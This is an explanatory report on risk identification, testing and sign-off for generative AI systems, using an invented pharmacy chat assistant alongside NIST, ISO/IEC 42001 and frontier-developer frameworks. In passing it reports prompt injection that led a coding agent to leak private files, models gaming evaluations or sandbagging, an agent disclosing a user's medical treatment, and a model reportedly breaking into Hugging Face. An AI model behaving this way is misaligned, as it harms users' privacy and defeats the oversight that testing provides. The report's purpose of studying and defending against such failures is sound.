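# Identifying, recording and approving risks in the testing of generative AI systems

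## What must be settled before a generative AI system is released

Generative AI systems, such as chat assistants built on large language models, produce text, images, audio or video in response to a request. They can give wrong answers, and people can use them to do harm. Before releasing one, an organisation therefore has to identify what could go wrong, test for it, and decide whether it can accept the risk that remains. A voluntary framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, guide much of this work, but organisations must still judge for themselves whether a particular product is safe enough to launch.

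### The basic terms, in one invented example

An invented example, with invented figures, introduces the terms. A pharmacy chain puts a chat assistant on its website. Customers ask it how much of a medicine to take, what the side effects are, and whether two products are safe together. It answers 100,000 of these questions a month. The chain pays a supplier for access to a language model rather than training its own. It has added written instructions (answer from the official leaflets, do not diagnose), a searchable store of those leaflets, a filter that passes some questions to a human pharmacist, and a chat window.

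The model is the trained network that the supplier provides. The system, which is what customers use, is the model plus its instructions, data sources, tools, filters and interface. The same model can do well in one system and badly in another. For example, it may quote a dose correctly when the search returns the right leaflet and make one up when the search returns the wrong one. The supplier is the developer because it trains the model, and the chain is the deployer because it makes a system available to users. An AI company that runs a chatbot on its own model is both a developer and a deployer.

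A hazard is something the system could do, or be used to do, that can lead to harm. Here, one hazard is that the assistant tells a parent to give a child too much medicine. A risk is a possible harm together with its severity and likelihood. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), the agency's supplement on generative AI, defines risk in almost the same way, as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. Suppose that 3,000 of the monthly questions concern children's doses, and that the model gives a dangerously high figure for one in every 1,000. It would then give three dangerous answers a month, any of which could put a child in hospital.

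A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe. The chain's filter sends questions about children's doses to a pharmacist, and in trials it catches 95% of them. This would reduce dangerous answers from three a month to 0.15 a month, or roughly two a year. That is the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. The estimate is probably too low, because it assumes that the filter's misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes. A rambling, misspelt question could easily get past the filter and also lead the model to make a mistake. If the filter caught only half of the questions that the model gets wrong, 18 dangerous answers a year would reach parents.

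A gate is a point in development that the system may not pass until someone has reviewed stated evidence. The chain might place one before a trial with its own staff and another before the public launch. At the last gate, the approver, who has the authority to accept the residual risk, decides whether to allow release. The sign-off is the record of that decision, its reasons and its conditions. Testing can help the chain choose between the estimates of two and 18, but it cannot establish that two is acceptable.

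### Why acceptance testing falls short

A company that buys ordinary software usually puts it through an acceptance test. Buyer and supplier agree on a list of inputs and the output each should produce, someone runs the inputs, and the buyer accepts the software if the outputs match. Language models violate two assumptions that *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) identifies in this kind of testing: that software behaves deterministically, and that testers have a well-defined "oracle", meaning a way to tell whether an output is correct.

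A language model normally picks each word partly by chance, so the same question can get a good answer one time and a bad one the next. If an assistant answers a certain question badly one time in 50, a tester who asks it once has a 98% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and a tester who asks it ten times still has about an 82% chance. If 200 customers ask that question every month, about four of them will get a bad answer each month.

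Testers also cannot list every possible input, because a chat window accepts anything a customer types. If the chain sells 1,000 medicines, customers could ask about 499,500 different pairs, and a question may also mention an age, a pregnancy or a third medicine. NIST warns that benchmark results may not carry over to real use, partly because models are sensitive to how people word a request and people use them in such varied settings.

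The missing oracle is a harder problem because it remains even when the tester has the answer on the screen. No specification contains every correct reply to a question about ibuprofen, and two replies with no sentence in common can both be right. Zhou counts an answer as a factual failure if it contradicts authoritative sources or omits a critical fact that a competent expert would consider necessary. Under that definition, an answer that gives the correct dose of paracetamol can still fail if it doesn't mention that many cold remedies also contain paracetamol. Someone with the right training has to make that judgement, or at least write the rules that software uses to make it.

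Model providers release new versions with different abilities and faults, and Zhou points out that this can change a product's behaviour with no visible change to the product's own code. The chain can also change the system's behaviour by editing its instructions or updating the leaflets. An acceptance test therefore describes the system only as it was on the day of the test. Zhou drew these points from earlier research and from work on one product, a help assistant in clinical research software, so they explain how such features fail but not how often.

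Conventional tests still suit the conventional parts of the system, such as the hand-over to a pharmacist. To test the answers, the chain needs a well-chosen sample of questions, repeated runs, and qualified people to mark the replies. It also needs to test again whenever a component changes.

### The sequence of tasks

The work divides into eight tasks, each of which supplies something that the next one needs.

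| Task | What the pharmacy chain does | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Asks pharmacists, customers and security staff how the assistant could cause harm, and studies past incidents | A list of hazards and the people each could hurt |
| Set requirements | Turns hazards and broad principles into behaviour that a tester can check | Requirements such as "asks for the child's age and weight before discussing a dose" |
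| Record | Enters each risk in a risk register, the maintained list of risks, and names a risk owner to manage it | A register with safeguards, owners and gaps in the evidence |
| Set pass marks | Fixes the result that each test must reach | Pass marks, with reasons, dated before testing |
| Test | Runs evaluations (repeatable tests with a measured result) and red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system fail) | Results, examples of failure and a new estimate of residual risk |
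| Check independently | Has someone who did not build the system examine the tests and repeat some of them | A judgement on how far the approver can rely on the evidence |
| Approve | Puts the register, the results and the independent judgement before the approver | A sign-off with conditions, or a refusal |
| Reopen | Watches live use, complaints and the supplier's notices for anything that undermines the sign-off | New hazards and changed facts, which go back to the first task |

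The order of some steps matters. Pass marks are set before testing because a team that has already seen a score of 97% will find it easy to argue that 97% was always enough. The risk register is also drawn up before testing, so that any untested risk shows up as a gap. The approver has to receive the results of the independent check before making a decision, because otherwise they would hear only from people with a launch date to meet.

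In practice the chain will repeat parts of the sequence several times. A red teamer may discover an unlisted hazard, which then needs its own requirement, register entry and pass mark. If the chain fixes a failure by rewriting the assistant's instructions, its earlier test results are for the previous version, and it has to work out which tests to run again.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

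NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of its AI Risk Management Framework, divides the work into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. NIST expects most users to begin with Govern and Map, lets them take the functions in any order after that, and warns that the actions are not a checklist.

The Govern function applies to the whole organisation. NIST asks for documented roles, an inventory of AI systems, staff training, and executives who take responsibility for risk decisions. It also asks for contingency plans in case a high-risk third-party system fails, so the pharmacy chain should know what its customers will see if the supplier's model goes down.

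Under Map, the organisation writes down what the system is for, who will use it and in what setting, and how likely and how large each impact is. NIST wants people from outside the development team to contribute, and wants bought-in components to be covered too. The organisation then makes an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The chain could decide at this point, before any testing, that its assistant should never discuss children's doses.

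Measure covers testing. The organisation chooses methods for its most significant risks first and documents any risk that it will not or cannot measure. It tests under conditions similar to real use and brings in independent assessors or internal experts who were not front-line developers of the system. Under the most demanding item, which concerns safety, the organisation should demonstrate that residual risk stays within its risk tolerance and that the system can fail safely when it has to operate beyond the limits of its knowledge.

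In NIST's Manage function, the organisation uses the results to decide whether development or deployment should proceed. It ranks the risks and decides whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each serious one. NIST also expects it to document residual risks to buyers and end users, to have a way of switching the system off, and to keep monitoring any pre-trained model it builds on.

The decision to release a system depends heavily on the organisation's "risk tolerance", which NIST leaves each organisation to set. A chain willing to tolerate 18 dangerous dose answers a year could work through all four functions of the framework in good faith and launch an assistant that a stricter chain would have stopped. Following the framework shows that an organisation has managed its risks in an orderly way, but it does not mean that NIST has judged the product.

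The framework dates from January 2023 and is still at version 1.0, but NIST is revising it, according to the agency's home page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*. Some of the changes will be political, because the White House instructed NIST in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to a notice on the online edition of *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). Version 1.0 has a whole category on workforce diversity and an item on environmental impact, so it is worth noting the version when citing the framework's numbering in a risk register. The 2024 supplement, which lists twelve risks of generative AI, may need similar changes. Recent US federal documents also use the term "super intelligence", which, as Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?*, currently covers the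 same systems as "AI" in federal law.

Organisations can be certified against ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in 2023. It sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines through which an organisation runs its AI work. The organisation must establish, implement, maintain and keep improving this system, according to the summary in OECD's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system (ISO/IEC 42001)* (2026). The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI products, as CEN's *EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) specifies, so both the pharmacy chain and its supplier could seek certification. BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), the British standards body's page for the same European edition, confirms that its requirements are identical to those of 2023, although the 2026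 date can mislead buyers into expecting changes.

The certificate covers the management system, not the products developed under it. ISO (2025) has since added a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, with rules for the bodies that audit and certify these systems. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) calls this a new certification market, which is a reason to ask who carried out an audit and what they know about AI. DQS, a certification body, cautions that meeting ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself mean complying with the EU's AI Act. If the supplier holds a certificate, the chain learns that an auditor has examined how the supplier runs its AI work, but not how often the model gets a child's dose wrong.

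### Frontier developers and deployers

Two kinds of organisation do this work, and they mostly look for different harms. A frontier developer trains the most capable general-purpose models, and its gravest risks are catastrophes, such as a model that helps someone build a biological weapon or that escapes human control. It cannot estimate how likely such an event is by counting past cases, the way the pharmacy chain can count bad dose answers, so it tests whether the model has the ability to cause the harm. It may also set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which its own policy requires stronger safeguards. At release it publishes a system card, a document reporting what it tested and found. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated frameworks for managing frontier risks in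 2025.

Findings about catastrophic risk go out of date quickly. In 2024 NIST cited studies in which language models gave minimal help with planning a biological attack beyond what a search engine offered. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. Testing has also become less reliable. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a developer could miss a dangerous ability before release.

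Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, adapt NIST's four functions to these models. They want a go/no-go decision at each major stage or investment, well before launch, and they want developers to track important risks that nobody can yet measure. They also repeat NIST's guidance that where catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage them.

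The pharmacy chain's harms are smaller, more frequent and easier to count. It knows roughly who its users are and employs people who can recognise a wrong answer. Banks are in a comparable position. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, has given its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI, with headings including defined purpose, risk classification, vendor risk, testing and independent challenge. Deployers like these usually cannot inspect the training data or repeat the developer's weapons tests.

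Barrett and colleagues sensibly suggest that an organisation should take responsibility for the tasks it has the information and ability to do, particularly where it is much better placed than others in the supply chain. Under that rule, the supplier tests the model for knowledge of weapons, and the chain using the model tests answers about doses. Responsibility for testing model updates is harder to assign, because the supplier knows what it has changed but the chain knows which questions are dangerous to get wrong. Unless their contract requires the supplier to give notice of updates, the chain may first hear of one from a customer.

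## How to identify the risks

A team identifies risks in five steps. It states the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, lists the people affected, maps the data, tools and permissions, identifies possible hazards, and ranks them. The first three steps limit which hazards the team can find later. For example, if nobody at a pharmacy chain has written down that parents will ask about children's doses, even a careful analysis may cover only adults' questions.

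### Describe the system and the people around it

The chain starts by writing a page on the assistant's purpose, which is to answer customers' questions about the medicines the chain sells, using the official leaflets. The page should also cover unwanted uses that the chain can predict. Barrett and colleagues ask developers to identify reasonably foreseeable "uses, misuses, and abuses". Misuse and abuse call for different safeguards, because a customer who asks how much of a human painkiller to give a dog means well and will probably accept a correction, while someone who wants to poison another person will keep rephrasing the question until the assistant answers.

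A lot of misuse is ordinary behaviour. Blum reports in *Misuse of AI chatbots in health care* that ECRI, a patient safety organisation, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots as the most significant health technology hazard for 2026. ECRI was concerned about general-purpose products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. People who describe a rash to those products will also describe it to a pharmacy's AI assistant, even if the welcome message excludes medical questions.

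The list of affected people should include more than the user. A child takes the dose that a parent looked up, and pharmacists who receive the questions that the filter passes on have less time for customers at the counter. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple way to get from people to harms, which is to list what each group values and then turn each value into a loss. Its example is an AI agent that resolves calendar clashes. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. Other people at a meeting value prompt notice, so another loss is finding out late that it has moved. The agent moves a work meeting to make room for the user's treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and it mentions the treatment in its email to colleagues even though nobody has attacked it.

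Barrett and colleagues also include groups and society among those affected, and list correlated failures as a factor that can make harm severe. If five pharmacy chains build their assistants on the same supplier's model, one fault could produce the same wrong dose in all five. A parent who checked one chain's answer with another chain's assistant could then get the same wrong dose again.

In the third step, the pharmacy chain lists what the assistant can read, what it can change, and who controls each part. Doshi and colleagues propose labelling every tool with its capabilities (such as read-only or read-write), the confidentiality of its data, and whether its output is trustworthy. A spreadsheet with those three columns would be enough for the chain.

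Combinations of permissions need particular attention. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, a site for sharing code, in which planted instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents. Reading files and publishing changes are both normal work for a coding agent. If the chain lets its assistant look up past purchases and send emails, customers' health data could leave the company in a similar way.

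### Four ways to generate hazards

Four common methods start from different places and so find different hazards.

| Method | Starting point | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working through a list | Risks that other people have named | Whole categories the team forgot, such as copyright | Details particular to the product |
| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Each step in a process | Single failures and their consequences | Harm that occurs when every part works as designed |
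| System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) | Losses, and the actions meant to prevent them | Missing, late or conflicting actions by people and software | Inventive attackers, unless the team adds them |
| Threat modelling | An attacker with an aim and some access | Deliberate abuse, including routes through several components | Honest mistakes |

Hospital teams mostly rely on FMEA. Of the 62 studies in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, 48 used a standard form of FMEA and 49 used only one method. One method is too few for a chat assistant, which can fail by accident, through poor design or under attack. A sensible minimum for the pharmacy would be NIST's list, an FMEA of the steps from question to answer, and a short threat model. STPA takes more work and is most useful where people and software share control, as they do when the assistant passes a question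 to a pharmacist.

### NIST's twelve risks

NIST's 2024 supplement lists twelve risks that are unique to generative AI or made worse by it. Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance* reprints its final text. The examples below are invented.

| Risk | What it covers | Example for the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN information or capabilities | Easier access to knowledge about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | A user asks which products would make a toxic gas |
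| Confabulation | False content stated with confidence, often called hallucination | The assistant makes up a maximum dose |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Threats, incitement, and encouragement of self-harm or crime | It gives a distressed customer information about overdosing |
| Data privacy | Leaks or misuse of personal data | A chat log reveals that a customer takes HIV medicine |
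| Environmental impacts | The resources that training and running models consume | A large model answers questions that a search box could handle |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Worse results for some groups, and outputs that are too alike | Answers are less accurate in Polish than in English |
| Human-AI configuration | Excessive trust, unjustified distrust or emotional attachment | A parent doesn't call a doctor because the assistant sounds sure |
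| Information integrity | False or misleading content, including large-scale disinformation | Someone uses it to write fake vaccine warnings |
| Information security | Help for hackers, and new ways to attack the system | Text planted in a leaflet changes the answers |
| Intellectual property | Unauthorised copying of protected material | The assistant reproduces pages of a paid drug reference |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Material such as child sexual abuse imagery and non-consensual intimate images | Limited exposure, because the assistant produces only text |
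| Value chain and component integration | Untraceable or poorly checked third-party components | The supplier updates the model without notice |

NIST accepts that much of the information relevant to CBRN risks is already public, but is concerned that language models could help people without scientific training to analyse and combine it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies*, 2024).

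NIST changed some of the risk names between the draft and the final version. The first risk was named "CBRN Information" in the April 2024 draft. BABL AI's *NIST Releases Groundbreaking Framework for Managing Risks in Generative AI* summarises that draft and uses a combined heading for toxicity, bias and homogenization. Summaries of the final version, such as the one by the law firm DLA Piper (2024), are safer to copy from.

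A list of risk categories helps a team avoid forgetting a whole category, but someone can tick "confabulation" without thinking of a specific event, such as the system giving a wrong answer about a cold remedy that also contains paracetamol. Under each category, the team should write either a specific event or a reason why the category does not apply.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

In an FMEA, the team draws the process as a sequence of steps, works out how each step could fail, and traces the effects. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) describes this as a bottom-up method in its survey of risk strategies. The team rates each failure for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. The team treats any failure with a number above a chosen cut-off as high-risk.

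The pharmacy's process has five steps: the customer types a question, the filter decides whether a pharmacist should take it, the search fetches a leaflet, the model writes an answer, and the chat window displays it. The search could fetch an adult leaflet for a question about a child, an outdated leaflet, or nothing at all. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) lists fifteen failures that can help identify further risks, including version drift, incorrect use of tools, and "context-boundary degradation", in which a model performs worse near the limit of the text it can take in. A customer who mentions kidney disease at the start of a long chat might later get an answer that ignores it.

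Suppose the chain scores the failure "states too high a dose for a child" on scales of 1 to 5, ignoring the filter at first. Severity is 5 because the child could die. Likelihood is 3 because the chain estimated three dangerous answers a month, and it defines a 3 as at least once a month but less than once a week. Difficulty of detection is 4 because most parents cannot tell a wrong dose from a right one. The result is 5 × 3 × 4 = 60, out of a possible 125.

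With the filter included, the score depends on which estimate of residual risk the chain uses. At two dangerous answers a year, likelihood drops to 2 and the score to 40. At 18 a year, which is still more than one a month, the score stays at 60. The team therefore needs to record which estimate it used.

Scores from different analyses are not comparable. *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods*, a review of studies in children's hospital care, includes one study that scored mistakes in drug calculation at 115 and another that scored dose calculation at 234. Both studies put the error in their high-risk group, but the first used a five-point scale for severity and a cut-off of 65, while the second used ten-point scales throughout and a cut-off of 150.

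*Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis, 2026) adapts a variant of FMEA to clinical text written by a language model. The study involved eight experts, five-point scales, and 36 hospital discharge summaries that the open model GPT-OSS 120B generated from four patients' records in Geneva. According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *New FMECA framework assesses patient safety risks in AI-generated clinical content*, the experts reached moderate to substantial agreement on which failures were present and on how severe and detectable they were. This is encouraging evidence that different clinicians can apply the method consistently, but four patients are too few to establish how often such summaries would endanger anyone.

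Language models can also help people write an FMEA. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues had physicists, quality engineers and software developers use four models to look for failures in a radiotherapy planning tool that experts had already analysed. They found 79 failure modes that the earlier analyses had missed, three of them high-risk. People with the right expertise still had to separate those three from the other 76.

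### System-theoretic process analysis

Harm can also occur when no component has broken. In STPA, a method used in industries such as aviation, analysts start with the losses they want to prevent. They draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the process and list the control actions, which are the decisions and commands that should keep it safe. They then look for four kinds of unsafe control action: a necessary action doesn't happen, an action happens when it shouldn't, an action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or an action stops too soon or continues too long.

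One control action in the pharmacy is handing a question to a pharmacist. The hand-over might not happen, because the filter doesn't recognise "my little one" as a child. It might happen too often, so that an urgent question waits behind forty about nappy cream. It might come too late, after the assistant has given a dose. Or it might end too soon, if the system closes it after the pharmacist answers the first question and the assistant deals with the parent's follow-up alone. An FMEA would probably catch the filter's mistake. It could easily miss the follow-up problem, because the filter, the pharmacist and the model would all have followed the process.

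Doshi and colleagues used an adapted form of STPA to get from hazards to rules that software can enforce. For the calendar agent, they derived the requirement that emails not contain private information without the user's permission. They turned this into a restriction on which data may flow into an email. Software outside the agent would check this restriction before the email is sent.

Doshi and colleagues tested a formal model of the design with Alloy, a tool that searches for sequences of steps that break a stated rule. Without the restrictions, Alloy quickly found ways for private data to reach an outside email. With them, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The guarantee covers only the modelled tools and sequences up to a fixed length, and it depends on accurate labels. If the calendar labels a clinic appointment as public, the restrictions will not stop the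 agent from including it in an outside email. The team had not yet built the enforcement software for real agents.

In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an existing proposal for keeping an AI system under control and produced a list of unsafe control actions. Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. That is plausible, but only one analyst applied it to one scenario, so the study doesn't show how much more STPA would find than a well-run discussion among experts.

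Software that performs hazard analysis has hazards of its own. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a safety-analysis tool based on a language model, treating the model, the checks on its output and the on-call engineer as controllers. The hazards it identifies include unlogged model calls, reports issued with unresolved validation errors, and tampered system descriptions that steer the analysis. If the pharmacy chain uses a language model to look for hazards, it should record the prompts, outputs and model version, and have a person check the results.

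### Threat modelling

To build a threat model, the team chooses a possible attacker and works out what that person wants, what access they have, and how they could succeed. Suppose a man wants to know what medicines his former partner takes. He knows her name and date of birth, and the assistant can look up past purchases, so he could pose as her and ask for a reminder of what she bought last month. The chain can then test this specific attack, and it has a reason to require a proper login before the assistant reveals any purchase.

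The team should repeat the exercise for people with other kinds of access, such as an employee who can edit the leaflets. At a frontier developer, the attacker may be someone trying to make a biological weapon. OpenAI divides that threat into five stages, from ideation to release, and tests what help its models give at each one.

Threat models are poor at identifying accidents, such as the pharmacy's assistant giving a parent the wrong dose without being attacked. They also depend on the team's knowledge of attackers, so a group of pharmacists and web developers will need help from someone who works in security.

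### Incidents and exploratory red teaming

Past incidents can reveal hazards that nobody on the team would have listed. MITRE (2024), a US non-profit research organisation, discusses a case in which Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer. According to the decision, customers could not be expected to know that some parts of the airline's website were more accurate than others. A New York City official cited the case as an example of what would be unacceptable in government services. Yet the city's own chatbot contradicted city policy on basic topics, and some of its answers could have led people to break the law. The city responded by adding a disclaimer and describing the launch as a period of testing. Knowing about the Air Canada case did not prevent similar errors, so the pharmacy chain should turn each relevant incident into questions to try on its own assistant.

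Public incident databases, complaints and user forums are worth searching. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) sorts risks reported by users of language models, including lost conversation history and mistakes in other languages as well as familiar problems such as made-up facts. These reports can show that a failure occurs, but they are a poor guide to how often, because people report only the mistakes they notice, and some, such as a plausible but dangerous drug dose, are hard to notice.

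In exploratory red teaming, testers look for new kinds of failure without a fixed script. The chain might give a pharmacist, a security tester and a few parents two days to try to get dangerous advice out of the assistant. The team would add any new kind of failure they find to the list of hazards. The testers' success rate would not estimate the failure rate in normal use, because they choose questions to cause trouble.

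The chain should specify what it means by "red teaming" before commissioning anyone to do it. Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, extracted 831 measures from 13 frameworks and found that the term referred to different people and activities. A supplier's statement that it has red-teamed a model therefore means little without details of who took part, what access they had and what they were trying to do.

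### Rank the hazards by severity first

The risk priority number has a well-known flaw, which appears when the chain scores three of its hazards.

| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product | Rank by product | Rank by severity first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States too high a dose for a child | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells a customer with a severe allergic reaction to wait | 5 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
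| Gives the wrong opening hours for a branch | 2 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 3 |

Multiplying the ratings ranks the wrong opening hours above advice that could kill someone. The ratings put harms in order but do not measure how much worse one is than another. Multiplication nevertheless treats a death, with severity 5, as exactly two and a half times as bad as a wasted trip to a closed shop, with severity 2. Very different risks can also receive the same score. A moderate harm with severity 3, likelihood 5 and detection 4 scores 60, the same as the overdose.

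To keep severe but rare hazards from ranking too low, a team can sort by severity first and use likelihood and difficulty of detection only to order hazards of equal severity. It can also rank hazards by multiplying the three scores, and review the most severe ones separately. *fNIRS in global child health research*, an FMEA of a brain-imaging project in Bangladesh, took the second approach because some severe but infrequent problems may need attention despite their low scores.

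Ranking hazards by severity makes the severity ratings matter more, so the chain has to define them. If 5 means "death or permanent injury", staff cannot easily give a 5 to every hazard that worries them, or lower a hazard's rating because it would be expensive to fix. Common minor failures still deserve attention, especially when they are cheap to correct. The ranked hazards then go into the risk register.

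### How frontier developers choose which catastrophes to track

Severity-first ranking gives a frontier developer only limited help, because many of its hazards would be catastrophic and have never occurred. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with this by selecting a few capabilities to track closely. It counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if the risk meets five criteria:

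- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: a plausible threat model leads to harm on the scale defined above.
- Net new: the harm was not possible at that scale, at that cost or for that kind of attacker with earlier tools, such as those available in 2021.
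- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would suffer the harm at once, or it would be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

In the April 2025 version, three categories qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI placed nuclear and radiological capabilities in a second group, "research categories", partly because it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. That group also includes sandbagging, where a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use.

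Requiring that a risk be measurable makes practical sense, since a threshold is of little use if no test can show when a model has reached it. But the requirement is questionable, because a danger can be serious before anyone knows how to measure it. For this reason, NIST and Barrett and colleagues want organisations to track risks they cannot yet measure. OpenAI partly addresses the problem by committing to develop threat models and tests for its research categories. The final criterion also excludes serious harms that build up slowly and remain reversible.

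These choices became controversial when OpenAI dropped persuasion from the framework in 2025. Its recent models had already reached "medium" risk in that category, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). Under its previous policy, OpenAI would not release a model above medium risk, according to Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), so a rise of one level in persuasion risk would have blocked a release.

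OpenAI explained that persuasion did not meet its criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It said it would rely on usage rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and on investigating misuse. An AI safety researcher outside the company, speaking anonymously to Goldman and Kahn, considered this reasonable because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and less clear-cut than help with a weapon. Courtney Radsch, who works on AI ethics, objected that persuasion could be extremely dangerous for children or for people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, worried about companies giving risks lower priority just as their systems came close to posing them.

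In 2026, a related category, harmful manipulation, returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote to meet Californian and EU requirements. The framework also covers cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control. Its definition of systemic risk includes contributing materially to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident. This financial threshold is less than a hundredth of the one in the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still uses for its own approach to the most serious risks.

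OpenAI has changed its handling of manipulation less than the new heading suggests. It estimates the probability and severity of harm in the other three categories, but calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and sets no risk tiers for it. It still considers monitoring after release a better way to deal with many manipulation risks than evaluating models beforehand.

The anonymous researcher has a point about measurement, since no laboratory test can predict how a model will affect an election. But researchers can measure whether a model changes opinions. Goldman and Kahn mention research at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with chatbots led people to question conspiracy theories. A developer could measure this effect before release and monitor for organised campaigns afterwards, since monitoring alone would detect a campaign only once it had begun.

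The five criteria may soon change. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. It had found that its Astra model might have reached the critical cybersecurity threshold, and another model had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that broke in because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

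## How to turn user safety and ethical principles into tests

Once a team has ranked its hazards, it has to specify what the system should do about each one, precisely enough for a tester to check. Many organisations also have published principles, such as avoiding harm, being fair and respecting privacy, but these are too broad to test directly. To test fairness, for example, someone first has to decide which kinds of unfairness matter in the product, what the system should do instead, and how much failure is tolerable.

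### From principle to pass mark

The team names the principle, describes the harm it is meant to prevent, writes a requirement for the system's behaviour, chooses a measure and sets a pass mark. The examples below show how the pharmacy chain might do this for three principles, using pass marks invented for this report.

| | Avoiding harm | Fairness | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A customer in crisis uses an answer to plan an overdose | Polish-speaking parents get worse advice than English-speaking ones | A man learns what medicines his former partner takes |
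| Requirement | If a customer shows signs of suicidal intent, the assistant withholds dangerous amounts, acknowledges the distress, gives a crisis line and offers a pharmacist | The same question gets the same dose and warnings in every supported language | The assistant reveals no purchases without a login, whatever the customer says |
| Measure | Share of replies in simulated conversations that meet all four parts | Share of correct and complete answers to matched questions in each language | Number of disclosures to testers posing as someone else |
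| Pass mark | At least 98%, and no reply that gives a dangerous amount | At least 97% in each language, and a gap of no more than two points | No disclosures |

The requirement is usually the hardest part of a test to write. A customer who asks how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous may be planning an overdose, or may have a toddler who has just opened the packet. A rule against ever discussing overdoses would prevent the system from helping the parent, so the chain's requirement depends on signs of intent, which may be spread over several messages. Clinicians mark replies separately on each of the requirement's four parts, because a reply can be kind, give the right phone number and still state a lethal amount. The system fails the test if any reply makes that mistake, however good the others are.

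For fairness, Zhou defines bias as a systematic difference in behaviour between groups that no clinically or operationally relevant factor justifies. For example, a customer's pregnancy justifies different advice about ibuprofen, but speaking Polish does not. To compare languages, the chain could write 300 questions, ask a bilingual pharmacist to translate them, and have pharmacists mark both sets of answers against the same criteria. Suppose 291 English answers (97%) and 276 Polish answers (92%) are correct and complete. The average is 94.5%, but Polish speakers get an incorrect or incomplete answer more than two and a half times as often (8% against 3%). The pass mark includes a minimum for each language as well as a limit on the gap, because with only the limit, the chain could pass by making its English answers worse.

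Where groups share a language, testers can change one detail of a question, such as the customer's name or spelling, and compare the answers over several runs of each version. Checking only for accuracy can miss unequal treatment. One of Zhou's examples is an assistant that gives fuller guidance to large academic centres than to small community sites, and every sentence of both answers could be true. The chain should also compare its safeguards across groups. A filter that catches 95% of English questions about children's doses may catch a much smaller share of the same questions in Polish.

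To test privacy, the chain can plant records of made-up customers in a test copy of its purchase database and then search every reply for them. Zhou also counts it as a privacy failure when logs keep sensitive prompts for longer than authorised, which a tester can find only by inspecting the logs. The supplier's own scores can't replace these checks. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) includes a personal-data score, which rose from 0.876 to 0.908 between two versions of ChatGPT's default model, but that score measures what the model writes and can't establish whether the chain's login works.

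### Users in distress

In a simple safety test, the tester asks for something forbidden, such as instructions for self-harm, and checks that the model withholds it. But a conversation can also harm users who ask for nothing forbidden. Someone in a manic state might describe a plan to give away their savings, and the model might warmly encourage it. Others may come to rely on a chatbot emotionally. OpenAI treats this as a concern when a user shows signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

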